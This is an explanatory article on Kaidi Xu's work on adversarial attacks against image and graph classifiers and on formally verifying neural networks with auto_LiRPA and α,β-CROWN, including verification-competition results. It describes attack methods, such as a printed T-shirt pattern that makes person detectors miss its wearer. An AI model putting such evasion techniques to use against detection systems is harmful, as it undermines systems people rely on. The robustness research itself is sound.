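# Kaidi Xu on the formal verification of neural networks

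## Kaidi Xu's career and his attacks on neural networks

Kaidi Xu is a computer scientist who works on the reliability of neural networks, particularly formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a network behaves as required for every input in a stated range. He co-developed auto_LiRPA, a library that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, and the verifier α,β-CROWN. Xu earned a bachelor's degree at Sichuan University in 2015 and a master's at the University of Florida in 2017, both in computer science, and completed his PhD at Northeastern University in Boston in 2021. He was an assistant professor at Drexel University in Philadelphia until 2025 and is now an associate professor at City University of Hong Kong.

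Several of Xu's early papers describe attacks, which are ways of making a network fail. In *Can We Trust AI?* (2021), a talk at the New Jersey Institute of Technology that shares its title with his doctoral thesis, Xu said that the field studies attacks to "build robust machine learning systems and explain DNNs" (deep neural networks). The talk covered two attacks on vision systems, then a defence for networks that process graphs, and finally provable bounds. He gave it again a month later at the University of Central Florida, changing "adversarial machine learning" in the abstract to "trustworthy machine learning". Drexel University listed the security problems of AI as his main interest, while his current profile at CityU emphasises the link between "rigorous theoretical guarantees" and practical robustness. His research is the only public guide to his views on AI risk and regulation.

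### Classifiers, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If a photograph of a goose scores 7.1 for "goose" and 4.6 for the next-highest class, the margin is 2.5. To make the network misclassify the photograph, an attacker must change the image so that the margin falls below zero.

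The network's layers turn the image into scores. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and, in the networks that matter most here, passes every sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without ReLUs, the stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. They make the network piecewise linear, with one linear piece for each pattern of units that are on or off.

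An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Most methods for finding one use the gradient, which in training shows how to adjust the weights to reduce errors. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the pixels so that the margin shrinks.

The perturbation set defines "slightly" by specifying all the changed inputs under consideration. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255, which lets every value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. People rarely notice such a change. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. With up to 17 permitted levels for each value, the number of pictures in the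 set can have up to 3,780 digits.

### Structured attacks on images

Earlier attacks had gone to one of two extremes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack (C&W) keeps the total change as small as possible but in practice changes nearly every pixel. The one-pixel attack changes very few pixels but has to change them drastically. In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for something in between, which they hoped would also reveal which parts of an image the network relies on. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2019, with Xu and Sijia Liu as equal first authors.

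Their method divides the image into small square blocks and charges a price for every block that the attack touches. If x is the image and δ the change, it looks for the δ that minimises

f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖² + τ Σ ‖δ_g‖

Here f measures how far the attacker's chosen wrong class still lags behind the best of the others, ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes, and the last term adds up the length of the change in each block g. The numbers γ and τ set the relative weights of the terms, and ε caps the change to any single value. The last term is the new one. Because it uses the length of each block's change and not the square, it has a kink at zero. Even a tiny change to a block therefore adds appreciably to the total, and the best solution leaves most blocks at exactly zero. The usual optimisers can't handle the kink, so the team gave each term its own copy of δ, solved for each copy with an explicit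 formula, and brought the copies into agreement over repeated rounds.

They tested the attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet (larger photographs), trying to make a network misclassify each image as each of nine wrong classes. In the average case both their attack and C&W succeeded every time, so the useful comparison is how much each attack had to change the images.

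| Dataset | Values changed, C&W | Values changed, structured attack | Overall size of change, C&W | Overall size of change, structured attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 493 | 119 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,956 | 487 | 0.347 | 0.353 |
| ImageNet | 263,140 | 52,328 | 0.679 | 1.06 |

"Overall size" is the square root of the sum of squared changes. On CIFAR-10, the structured attack changed about a sixth as many values, with practically the same overall size. On ImageNet, the overall size grew by more than half, so the paper's claim that changing fewer values doesn't increase distortion is slightly overstated.

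The surviving blocks were in meaningful parts of the image. To make a network read a handwritten 4 as a 3, the attack altered pixels where the strokes of a 3 would run. To make it classify a goose as a sorrel horse, the attack mainly changed the goose's head. Xu and colleagues tested this more systematically with class activation maps, which are heat maps of the regions that drive a network's score for a class. They computed the share of each change that fell inside those regions. Over 500 ImageNet examples, it was 0.77 for the structured attack and 0.65 for C&W. In photographs that contained both the true object and the target object, such as a pug beside a street sign, the changes weakened the region supporting the true label and strengthened the one supporting the target. At least in these cases, adversarial changes act on the evidence the network was already using rather than adding random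 noise. The gain over C&W is moderate, though, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it looks small with a second kind of map, which rates single pixels.

### The adversarial T-shirt

An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel, but one working through a camera controls only an object in the scene, and the pattern on it has to work after printing, in different lighting and at different distances. By 2019 researchers had managed this with spectacle frames, stickers on stop signs and a cardboard patch held in front of the body. These objects are all rigid, and when the viewpoint changes, a flat sign's appearance changes only in rotation, scale and perspective, which a few numbers can describe. A shirt also wrinkles constantly as its wearer walks, and every wrinkle distorts the pattern.

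Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, published at the ECCV conference in 2020, dealt with this by measuring the wrinkles. Xu was then a doctoral student in the laboratory of Xue (Shelley) Lin, who told Northeastern University's *This T-shirt could make you invisible to deep neural networks* that the final aim was secure systems and that measuring their weaknesses came first. The team filmed people walking in a shirt with a printed checkerboard and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then described the movement of the cloth with a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that takes its name from the bending of a thin metal sheet. A point with coordinates (φ, ψ) moves, in each direction, by

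a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

where rᵢ is the distance from the point to the i-th tracked corner. The first three terms shift, stretch and shear the sheet as a whole, and each term in the sum adds a local bend around one corner.

The team used this model of cloth to choose a pattern by Expectation over Transformation, an existing method for finding a pattern that works on average over many simulated views instead of in one picture. The views varied in warp, printed colours, brightness, scale and blur. To attack the detector YOLOv2, the team tried to lower the highest probability it gave to any box marked "person". They also targeted Faster R-CNN, another network that draws boxes around the objects it finds.

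The team used 40 short videos from four scenes for training. For the digital test, they inserted the pattern into ten other videos. For the physical test, they printed it on a white shirt and filmed 24 new videos of two or three people walking, one of them wearing the shirt. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the person in ordinary clothes. This rule is sensible because it excludes frames in which the detector was simply failing.

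| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cardboard patch | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

In filmed tests against YOLOv2, about half of the improvement over the earlier patch comes from the cloth model and half from the rest of the method. Press accounts often give higher figures. VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*, for example, reported 79% and 63%, from the first preprint. The shirt works on object detection, as Lin explains in Northeastern University's *This ugly t-shirt makes you invisible to facial recognition tech*. Despite that article's headline, the shirt has nothing to do with identifying faces.

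Success varied considerably around these averages. Against YOLOv2, it was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. It held up at 59% in new places with new people, but fell to 32% when the wearer sat down and hid part of the pattern. It also dropped sharply once the camera was 30 degrees to the side, and beyond seven metres the camera could not make out the pattern. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that printed-clothing attacks generally had this problem with angle. They addressed it by covering whole garments with a texture that works from several sides.

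A shirt pattern designed for one detector fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. The weak cardboard patch did about as well (10%), so very little of the shirt's improvement seems to have transferred. The team also optimised one pattern against both detectors, which required access to both networks in advance, and gave extra weight to whichever was harder to fool. That pattern had a success rate of 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN in the digital test.

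Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv2 from 2017, and several generations of detectors with other architectures and training data have since replaced them in new systems. The pattern transferred poorly even between these two detectors, so the 57% success rate can't be used to estimate how well the shirt would work against a camera system in use today. The finding that a printed pattern on moving cloth can defeat a detector still holds, and it had been in doubt after the cardboard patch failed on a shirt.

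### Attacking and defending graph networks

Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, using information from each node's neighbours. In the common type, each layer replaces the numbers that describe a node with a weighted mixture of its own numbers and its neighbours', and then applies a ReLU. In a collection of scientific papers joined by citations, for instance, such a network can infer a paper's subject partly from the papers around it. An attacker who adds or removes a few edges changes the information that nodes receive. But an edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel in an image can. This leaves no gradient to follow, and some earlier researchers had concluded that gradient methods did not directly apply.

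In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) got around this with a relaxation. They gave each possible edge change a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and capped the sum of the values at the attacker's budget. The nodes' margins then vary smoothly with these values, so the method can use gradient descent, moving the values back into the permitted range whenever a step takes them outside it. It then treats the final values as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of edge changes from them, and keeps the most damaging set within the budget. Xu and Hongge Chen were joint first authors on the paper, which appeared at IJCAI.

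They tested the attack on two citation datasets, Cora and Citeseer, with 1,000 test nodes each. The number of edges it could change was limited to 5% of the number already there. The attack raised the network's error rate from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. A greedy search, which picks changes one at a time, raised it to 25.2% and 34.6%. When the network could retrain in response, the new attack did slightly better than the best existing one on Cora and no better on Citeseer, though they warn that retraining may itself have harmed the network.

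The attack then became part of a defence called adversarial training, which alternates between two steps. One step looks for the edge changes that most hurt the current network, and the other adjusts the weights to reduce the error under those changes. This training needed 1,000 rounds, whereas ordinary training needs about 200. On Cora it gave the following error rates, in per cent.

| Edges the attacker may change | Ordinary training | Trained against 5% | Trained against 10% | Trained against 20% |
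|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Training against attacks with a 5% budget removes more than half of the damage from such an attack and barely lowers accuracy on the unaltered graph, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker with twice that budget. Training against a 20% budget protects against a wider range of attacks but lowers accuracy by three points when there is no attack. Xu and colleagues recommended 10% as the compromise.

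### The limit of testing by attack

The defended network's 22.0% error was measured under one attack, the same one it had been trained against. A better search might find more damaging edges within the same 5% limit, so the worst-case error is at least 22.0%, but nobody knows its exact value. One bad input is enough to prove that a network has a flaw, and anyone can check it by running the network. Proving that there is no flaw requires showing that every input in the perturbation set is safe, and a failed attack has tested only a tiny fraction of them.

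In the structured-attack paper, Xu and colleagues also tested their method on a digit classifier that another group had hardened by adversarial training. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 1% of images when it could change pixels by up to 0.1, on 2% at 0.2, and on 10% at 0.3. Two other attacks gave nearly identical rates. At 0.4 the structured attack succeeded on 99%. For any image in the 90% that withstood the attack at 0.3, the experiment cannot distinguish a network with no adversarial example from a search that missed one. Agreement among the three attacks doesn't resolve this, because all three follow gradients and may miss the same adversarial examples.

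In slides for a workshop at UBC, Bo Li (2023) lists dozens of defences from 2015 onwards that are supported only by tests, and warns that attackers can adapt and break such defences again. Li's answer is certification, which requires a proof covering the whole perturbation set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certification also has serious gaps, including the risk that users will expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than the proof delivers.

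## Proving bounds on a network's output: auto_LiRPA, α-CROWN and β-CROWN

To state exactly what a proof of robustness must show, researchers add one more step to the network, which computes the correct class's margin over one chosen wrong class. The extended network is a function f with this margin as its only output. If C stands for the perturbation set, the verification problem is to prove or disprove that

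f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C.

With ten classes, each image gives nine such problems, one for each wrong class. An input in C with f(x) < 0 is a counterexample. A proof needs a lower bound, a number that f never falls below in C. If the lower bound is zero or more, the property holds. If it is negative, the question stays open, because the true minimum may still be zero or more.

A verifier is sound if its "proved" answers are always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no. A program that computes one lower bound and stops can be sound, but it isn't complete.

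Complete verification can require a lot of computation. If n ReLUs can each be on or off within C, the network can have as many as 2ⁿ linear pieces there. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard. ReLUs can imitate logical operations such as AND and OR, so a network can encode a logical formula. A method that solved every verification problem quickly would therefore also quickly decide whether any given formula can be true. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

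### Bounding a network with straight lines

A network with one ReLU is enough to show how the bounds work. Take

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1.

This equals |x| + 0.5, so its true minimum is 0.5 and the property holds. The simplest way to try to prove this is interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Here 2·ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so f is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. That bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because it adds the lowest value of 2·ReLU(x), which occurs when x is zero or negative, to the lowest value of −x, which occurs only at x = 1.

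Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by keeping track of how each quantity depends on x. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and its output is z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and its output is 0. Only an unstable ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, needs an approximation, and two straight lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

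The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for any slope α from 0 to 1.

Bound propagation carries these lines through the network. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, works backward from the output. The last layer gives f as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. For a lower bound on f, the algorithm replaces each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of ReLU inputs. Each input is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the algorithm substitutes that sum exactly and reaches that layer's ReLUs. It repeats these steps until only the network's input x is left, which gives a bound of the form f(x) ≥ a·x + b.

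Finding the lowest value of this linear function needs no search. If C contains every x within distance ε of the original input x₀, measured in the ℓp norm, the minimum is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

When every pixel may change by up to ε, p is infinite and q is 1. The sum is then smallest when each pixel changes by ε in the direction that lowers the sum, so the bound drops by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

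In the example, the ReLU has the positive weight 2, so the lower line applies and f(x) ≥ (2α − 1)x + 0.5. The minimum over the interval is 0.5 − |2α − 1|. With α = 0 or α = 1 this is −0.5, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5 the two terms in x cancel, so the bound is 0.5, which completes the proof.

The algorithm also needs l and u for every ReLU in the network. It can get them by treating each ReLU's input as an output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. It can also get them from interval arithmetic, which takes less computation but gives looser bounds.

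### auto_LiRPA: bounds for any architecture

Before 2020, researchers derived these calculations by hand, one architecture at a time, for residual, recurrent, graph and other networks. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared this to working out gradients by hand before automatic differentiation. Their library, auto_LiRPA, automates these derivations (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). Xu, Zhouxing Shi and Huan Zhang contributed equally to the paper.

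Deep-learning software represents a network as a computational graph, in which each node is an operation and arrows show which operations use its result. To compute gradients, the software needs only a derivative rule for each type of operation, and it chains the rules together. auto_LiRPA computes bounds in the same way, using a rule for each type of operation that turns a linear bound in terms of the operation's output into one in terms of its inputs. If several later operations use the same value, the program processes all of them and adds up their coefficients before moving on. Xu and colleagues proved that this procedure gives valid bounds on any graph without loops.

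The perturbation can also be a change to text. In one experiment, the team let an attacker replace up to six words of a film review with synonyms. They found the worst combination by going through the sentence word by word and recording the lowest value reachable with each number of replacements. For a normally trained Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, interval arithmetic gave proofs for 0.6% of test sentences and linear bounds for 38.7%. When the team included the bounds in training, these figures rose to 76.6% and 77.4%. Training can adapt a network to a loose bound, so the quality of the bound matters most for networks that weren't trained for verification.

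Training with bounds means minimising an upper limit on the worst loss anywhere in C, where the loss is the number that training normally reduces. Earlier methods bounded the correct class's margin over each of the K classes separately and put the results into the loss, so the cost grew with K. The 2020 paper introduced loss fusion, which makes the loss itself the output of the graph. For a classifier the usual loss is the logarithm of

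S = Σ exp(−mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the margin over class i. By bounding S directly, the program handles one output instead of K. The cost falls from K times that of an ordinary pass through the network to a fixed small multiple of it, and the bound is never looser than the old one if both start from the same limits on the margins.

On CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the best network had a verified error of 66.62%, slightly better than the previous best of 66.94%. This means that for about two thirds of the test images, the network's answer was either wrong or not proven robust. The guarantee also came with a large loss of accuracy, as the network misclassified 53.71% of unaltered images. A strong gradient attack produced an error of 64.31%, so the true worst-case error lies between 64.31% and 66.62%. Attacks alone can't establish that upper bound.

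The larger advance was in scale. With loss fusion, training took roughly 3 to 5 times as long as normal training. Without it, training ran out of memory on two of the four CIFAR-10 networks and on all four networks for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The best verified error on Tiny ImageNet was 84.14%, at the much smaller limit of 1/255.

### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

CROWN chooses each slope α by a quick rule. In the one-ReLU example, a poor choice gave no answer where a better one would have given a proof. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead used gradients to adjust the slopes and raise the lower bound. This method later became known as α-CROWN. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point without losing soundness. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2021, with Xu and Zhang as equal first authors.

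Most complete verifiers at the time used linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. They gave the solver three constraints for each unstable ReLU: its output is at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. If l and u are fixed, the best possible slopes give exactly the same answer as this linear program, so tuning the slopes may be faster than solving the program but cannot be more accurate.

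But l and u can change too, because bound propagation computes them using the slopes in earlier layers. Adjusting those slopes with the gradient can narrow the interval for a later ReLU, which brings that ReLU's two lines closer together and raises the final bound. A linear program can't do this, because the problem is no longer linear once l and u are variables. In a test that Xu and colleagues plotted, the tuned bound soon became tighter than the one from a linear program built on the initial intervals. A new linear program built on the improved intervals gave a slightly tighter bound still.

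Other groups now rely on the method. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe auto_LiRPA as its most widely used implementation and the basis of two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Their C++ version, Luna, ran about two to three times as fast on a GPU and gave similar or slightly tighter bounds on 11 sets of test problems. Luna's separate code base is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on one team's software.

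### Branch and bound, and how it can fail

Even the best slopes often leave the bound below zero. Branch and bound then picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. Within each case that ReLU is linear and needs no approximation, so the bound usually improves. The program discards the cases it has proved and splits the others again, until it has proved them all or found a counterexample.

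*Fast and Complete* used tuned bound propagation for this instead of linear programming, and processed up to 400 cases at once on a GPU. The team tested it on three small CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. In each problem, the verifier had to show that no permitted change would make the network choose a particular wrong class. On the deepest network, the average time fell from 2,855 seconds with a basic linear-programming verifier to 82 seconds. On the hardest problems for the smallest network, it fell only from 2,875 to 634 seconds, about the same as a rival GPU method.

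The full speedup required both batching and tuned slopes. Processing cases in batches with untuned slopes was slightly slower than linear programming, because the bounds were so loose that splitting hardly helped. Tuned slopes without batches were 2 to 10 times as fast as linear programming, and the combination was 4.5 to 44 times as fast. The new verifier was faster because it spent very little time on each case, even though it examined far more of them, averaging 96,755 against 1,843 on the hardest set.

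When bound propagation handles the case z ≥ 0, it makes the ReLU linear but still minimises over the whole of C, including inputs that the case excludes. Earlier researchers had mostly overlooked this problem. In the running example, the case x ≥ 0 gives f(x) = x + 0.5, which is at least 0.5, but propagation takes the minimum over all x from −1 to 1 and returns −0.5. The program could fix this by restricting x to values from 0 to 1. In a real network, z depends on many pixels at once, and the condition z ≥ 0 doesn't translate into new limits on each pixel.

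Xu and colleagues used a small example to show that this error can make a verifier incomplete. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), computed by two separate units, with x again between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, so f(x) ≥ 0 is true. Splitting both units gives four cases, two of which are contradictory because they require x to be negative for one unit and non-negative for the other. In one of these, f becomes 0 − x, and propagation gives a lower bound of −1. No unstable ReLU is left to split, so the verifier can never prove that f(x) ≥ 0.

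A linear program would detect the contradiction, so the team ran one only when propagation was stuck or too many cases had accumulated (the limit was 12,000). They proved that checking the fully split cases this way restores completeness, although the hardest problems then require the slow solver again.

### β-CROWN: putting the split into the bound

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for that solver. It uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to replace a constraint with an extra term of adjustable weight. Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and Xu contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS.

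For the case z ≥ 0, the method subtracts βz from f, where β ≥ 0. In this case βz is at least zero, so f − βz is no greater than f. Any lower bound on f − βz over the whole of C is therefore also a lower bound on f wherever z ≥ 0. For the case z < 0, the method adds βz, which is zero or negative there, and the same reasoning applies. The bound is sound for every β ≥ 0, although a bad choice of β makes it weak.

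In the case x ≥ 0 of the running example, subtracting βx from x + 0.5 gives (1 − β)x + 0.5, whose minimum from −1 to 1 is 0.5 − |1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the earlier bound of −0.5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5, the true minimum. With β = 3 it is −1.5, which is correct but useless. In the symmetric case x < 0, f(x) is −x + 0.5, and adding βx with β = 1 again gives 0.5. The same step fixes the contradictory case of the two-unit network, where f was −x and one of the conditions was x < 0. Adding x there gives a bound of 0.

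In a deep network, each split ReLU has its own β, and backward substitution carries the extra terms to the input. The β values and the slopes are tuned together using gradients. Wang and colleagues proved that, with l and u fixed, the best β values and slopes give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions. They also proved that branch and bound with this method is complete without a separate solver.

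Their main test used 100 problems for each of the same three CIFAR-10 architectures. The table gives the average time per problem and, in brackets, the share unsolved after an hour.

| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (BaBSR) | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
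| β-CROWN, same rule for choosing splits | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, newer rule for choosing splits | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, since both methods choose which ReLU to split in the same way. Accounting for the splits made verification about 3 to 17 times as fast, although the figures for the older methods come from their own authors and the hardware may have differed. An unsolved problem counts as 3,600 seconds, so three failures account for 108 of the 118 seconds in the base network's average in the last row. β-CROWN solved the other problems in about ten seconds each.

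The method is also useful if it stops early, since the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still valid. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 2/255, it certified 46.5% of images in about 32 seconds each. An earlier verifier had certified 32.8% and needed more than 25 hours per image. It used semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is usually tighter but far slower. Attacks showed that the true figure was at most 65.0%, so nearly a fifth of the images had neither a proof nor a counterexample. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that verifiers of this kind were limited to networks far below ImageNet scale, and that completeness was hard to guarantee for activation functions that don't consist of straight pieces.

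### Later additions

Three later methods, all now part of the α,β-CROWN verifier, address weaknesses in this design. Xu was an equal first author of *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced GCP-CROWN. This method uses cutting planes, which are extra constraints that can link ReLUs in different layers and tighten the relaxation without excluding anything the network can do. A conventional solver finds them on the CPU while the GPU works through the cases, and this combination solved all 300 problems behind the table above in an average of about three to four seconds each. Xu did not co-write the papers on the other two methods. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended splitting to functions other than ReLU, where zero may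 be a poor place to split, and raised the share of problems solved on one network with sine activations from 4% to 60%. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed to improve l and u. Existing verifiers calculate these intervals once and keep them fixed during splitting, because a network has far more hidden units than outputs. *Clip-and-Verify* uses the conditions from each split to tighten the intervals with little computation, which reduced the number of cases by as much as 96%.

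## What the verification competitions show, and what a proof leaves out

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, compares verifiers more fairly than the β-CROWN paper could, because its organisers run every tool themselves.

### How VNN-COMP works

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) sets out the current rules. The competition is made up of benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. Each problem combines a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark should total no more than six hours. All networks are in the ONNX file format and all properties are in VNN-LIB. Each team picks one of three kinds of rented Amazon machine, which cost about the same but differ in their balance of CPU and GPU power.

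A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it stops without an answer or runs out of time. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best total becomes 100, so 12 problems about controllers count as much as 1,080 about classifying sentences. In 2026 NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, solved 963 of the sentence problems but scored zero on that benchmark because 86 penalties made its total negative.

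Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed 7 of the 24 in 2026. Its verifier lost points only on those seven that year, although proposing them could have given it an advantage.

### α,β-CROWN's record

α,β-CROWN came first every year from 2021 to 2026. Xu's CityU profile claims the titles from 2021 to 2024. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list him among the team's eight members, under the leadership of Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi. He is not on the later teams. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, name a team entirely from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, led by the student Xiangru Zhong with Zhang as faculty adviser. The 2026 team was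 also all from Illinois, with the same leaders, although the summary tables for both years still include Drexel among its institutions. The verifier continues to use auto_LiRPA, α-CROWN, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, all of which Xu co-wrote, so the last two wins still count as evidence for his methods.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 and NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2. The 2026 result was closer. The table shows the first four verifiers and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

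| Verifier | Score (of 2,400) | Problems solved (of 3,373) | Proofs | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |

A penalty means a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. In the extended track, which covers benchmarks that fewer teams voted for, α,β-CROWN scored 600 out of 600 and Vibecheck scored 574.

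Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple as a baseline. It tries a gradient attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds with auto_LiRPA, without branch and bound. It solved 46% of the problems, mostly by finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN produced more than three times as many proofs. This gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds, although SuperSimple was also at a disadvantage because it ran without a GPU.

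### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning they directed an AI to write the code. It combines known techniques, including α-CROWN's tuning of slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". Vibecheck solved 98% as many problems as α,β-CROWN, and one benchmark of traffic-sign networks accounts for 39 points of the 65-point gap between them. nnenum, an older verifier from Bak's group that runs on the CPU, solved 1,378 problems and came eleventh.

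Bak also helps to organise the competition. This is common in a small field, and six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 report had their own verifier in the competition. The organisers publish the result files, scoring scripts and evaluation platform, so outsiders can check the ranking.

The near-tie suggests that two people with AI tools can now rebuild most of what several research groups developed over years, if the methods and code are public. α,β-CROWN's engineering lead may therefore not last, though the ideas behind it remain in use. The result is weaker evidence that AI can invent verification methods, since most of Vibecheck's techniques were already in the literature. Errors in verifiers also become a more pressing problem, because people can now produce complex verification code much faster than they can review it.

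### False proofs

An incorrect "proved" result is harder to catch than a false counterexample. If two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the incorrect "proved" result earns full points.

In 2023, a verifier called Marabou returned "proved" for every problem in a benchmark of small vision Transformers, and the α,β-CROWN team later discovered that these answers were unsound. As Brix and colleagues explain, Marabou relied on an external solver that could report that no counterexample existed when there was one. The benchmark was poorly suited to exposing the error because its designers had removed the problems for which an attack could find a counterexample. In 2026, another verifier, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 problems in the same benchmark, while α,β-CROWN did so for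 123. ACT's answers earned full marks because no other tool found a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points as a result, its largest loss of the year. The answers may be right, but ACT's 10 penalties on two other benchmarks are a reason for caution.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built problems whose correct answers are known in advance. They picked a random counterexample for an input and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attacks elsewhere in the perturbation set. They kept only the counterexamples that a stronger attack still failed to find. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Two of its authors, Huan Zhang and Zhouxing Shi, are also developers of α,β-CROWN. In a 60-problem version at VNN-COMP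 2026, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the year and NeuralSAT received eight.

Another benchmark with known answers consists of networks built from random logical formulas, using the same idea as the proof that verification is NP-hard. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems correctly, though it may still have other bugs.

### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a network slightly different from the one in use. The theorems behind α-CROWN and β-CROWN assume exact real numbers, but computers round to a limited number of digits. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. If it subtracts first and then adds 4, it gets 4. The order of additions in a real network depends on the hardware and software, and can change from one run to the next.

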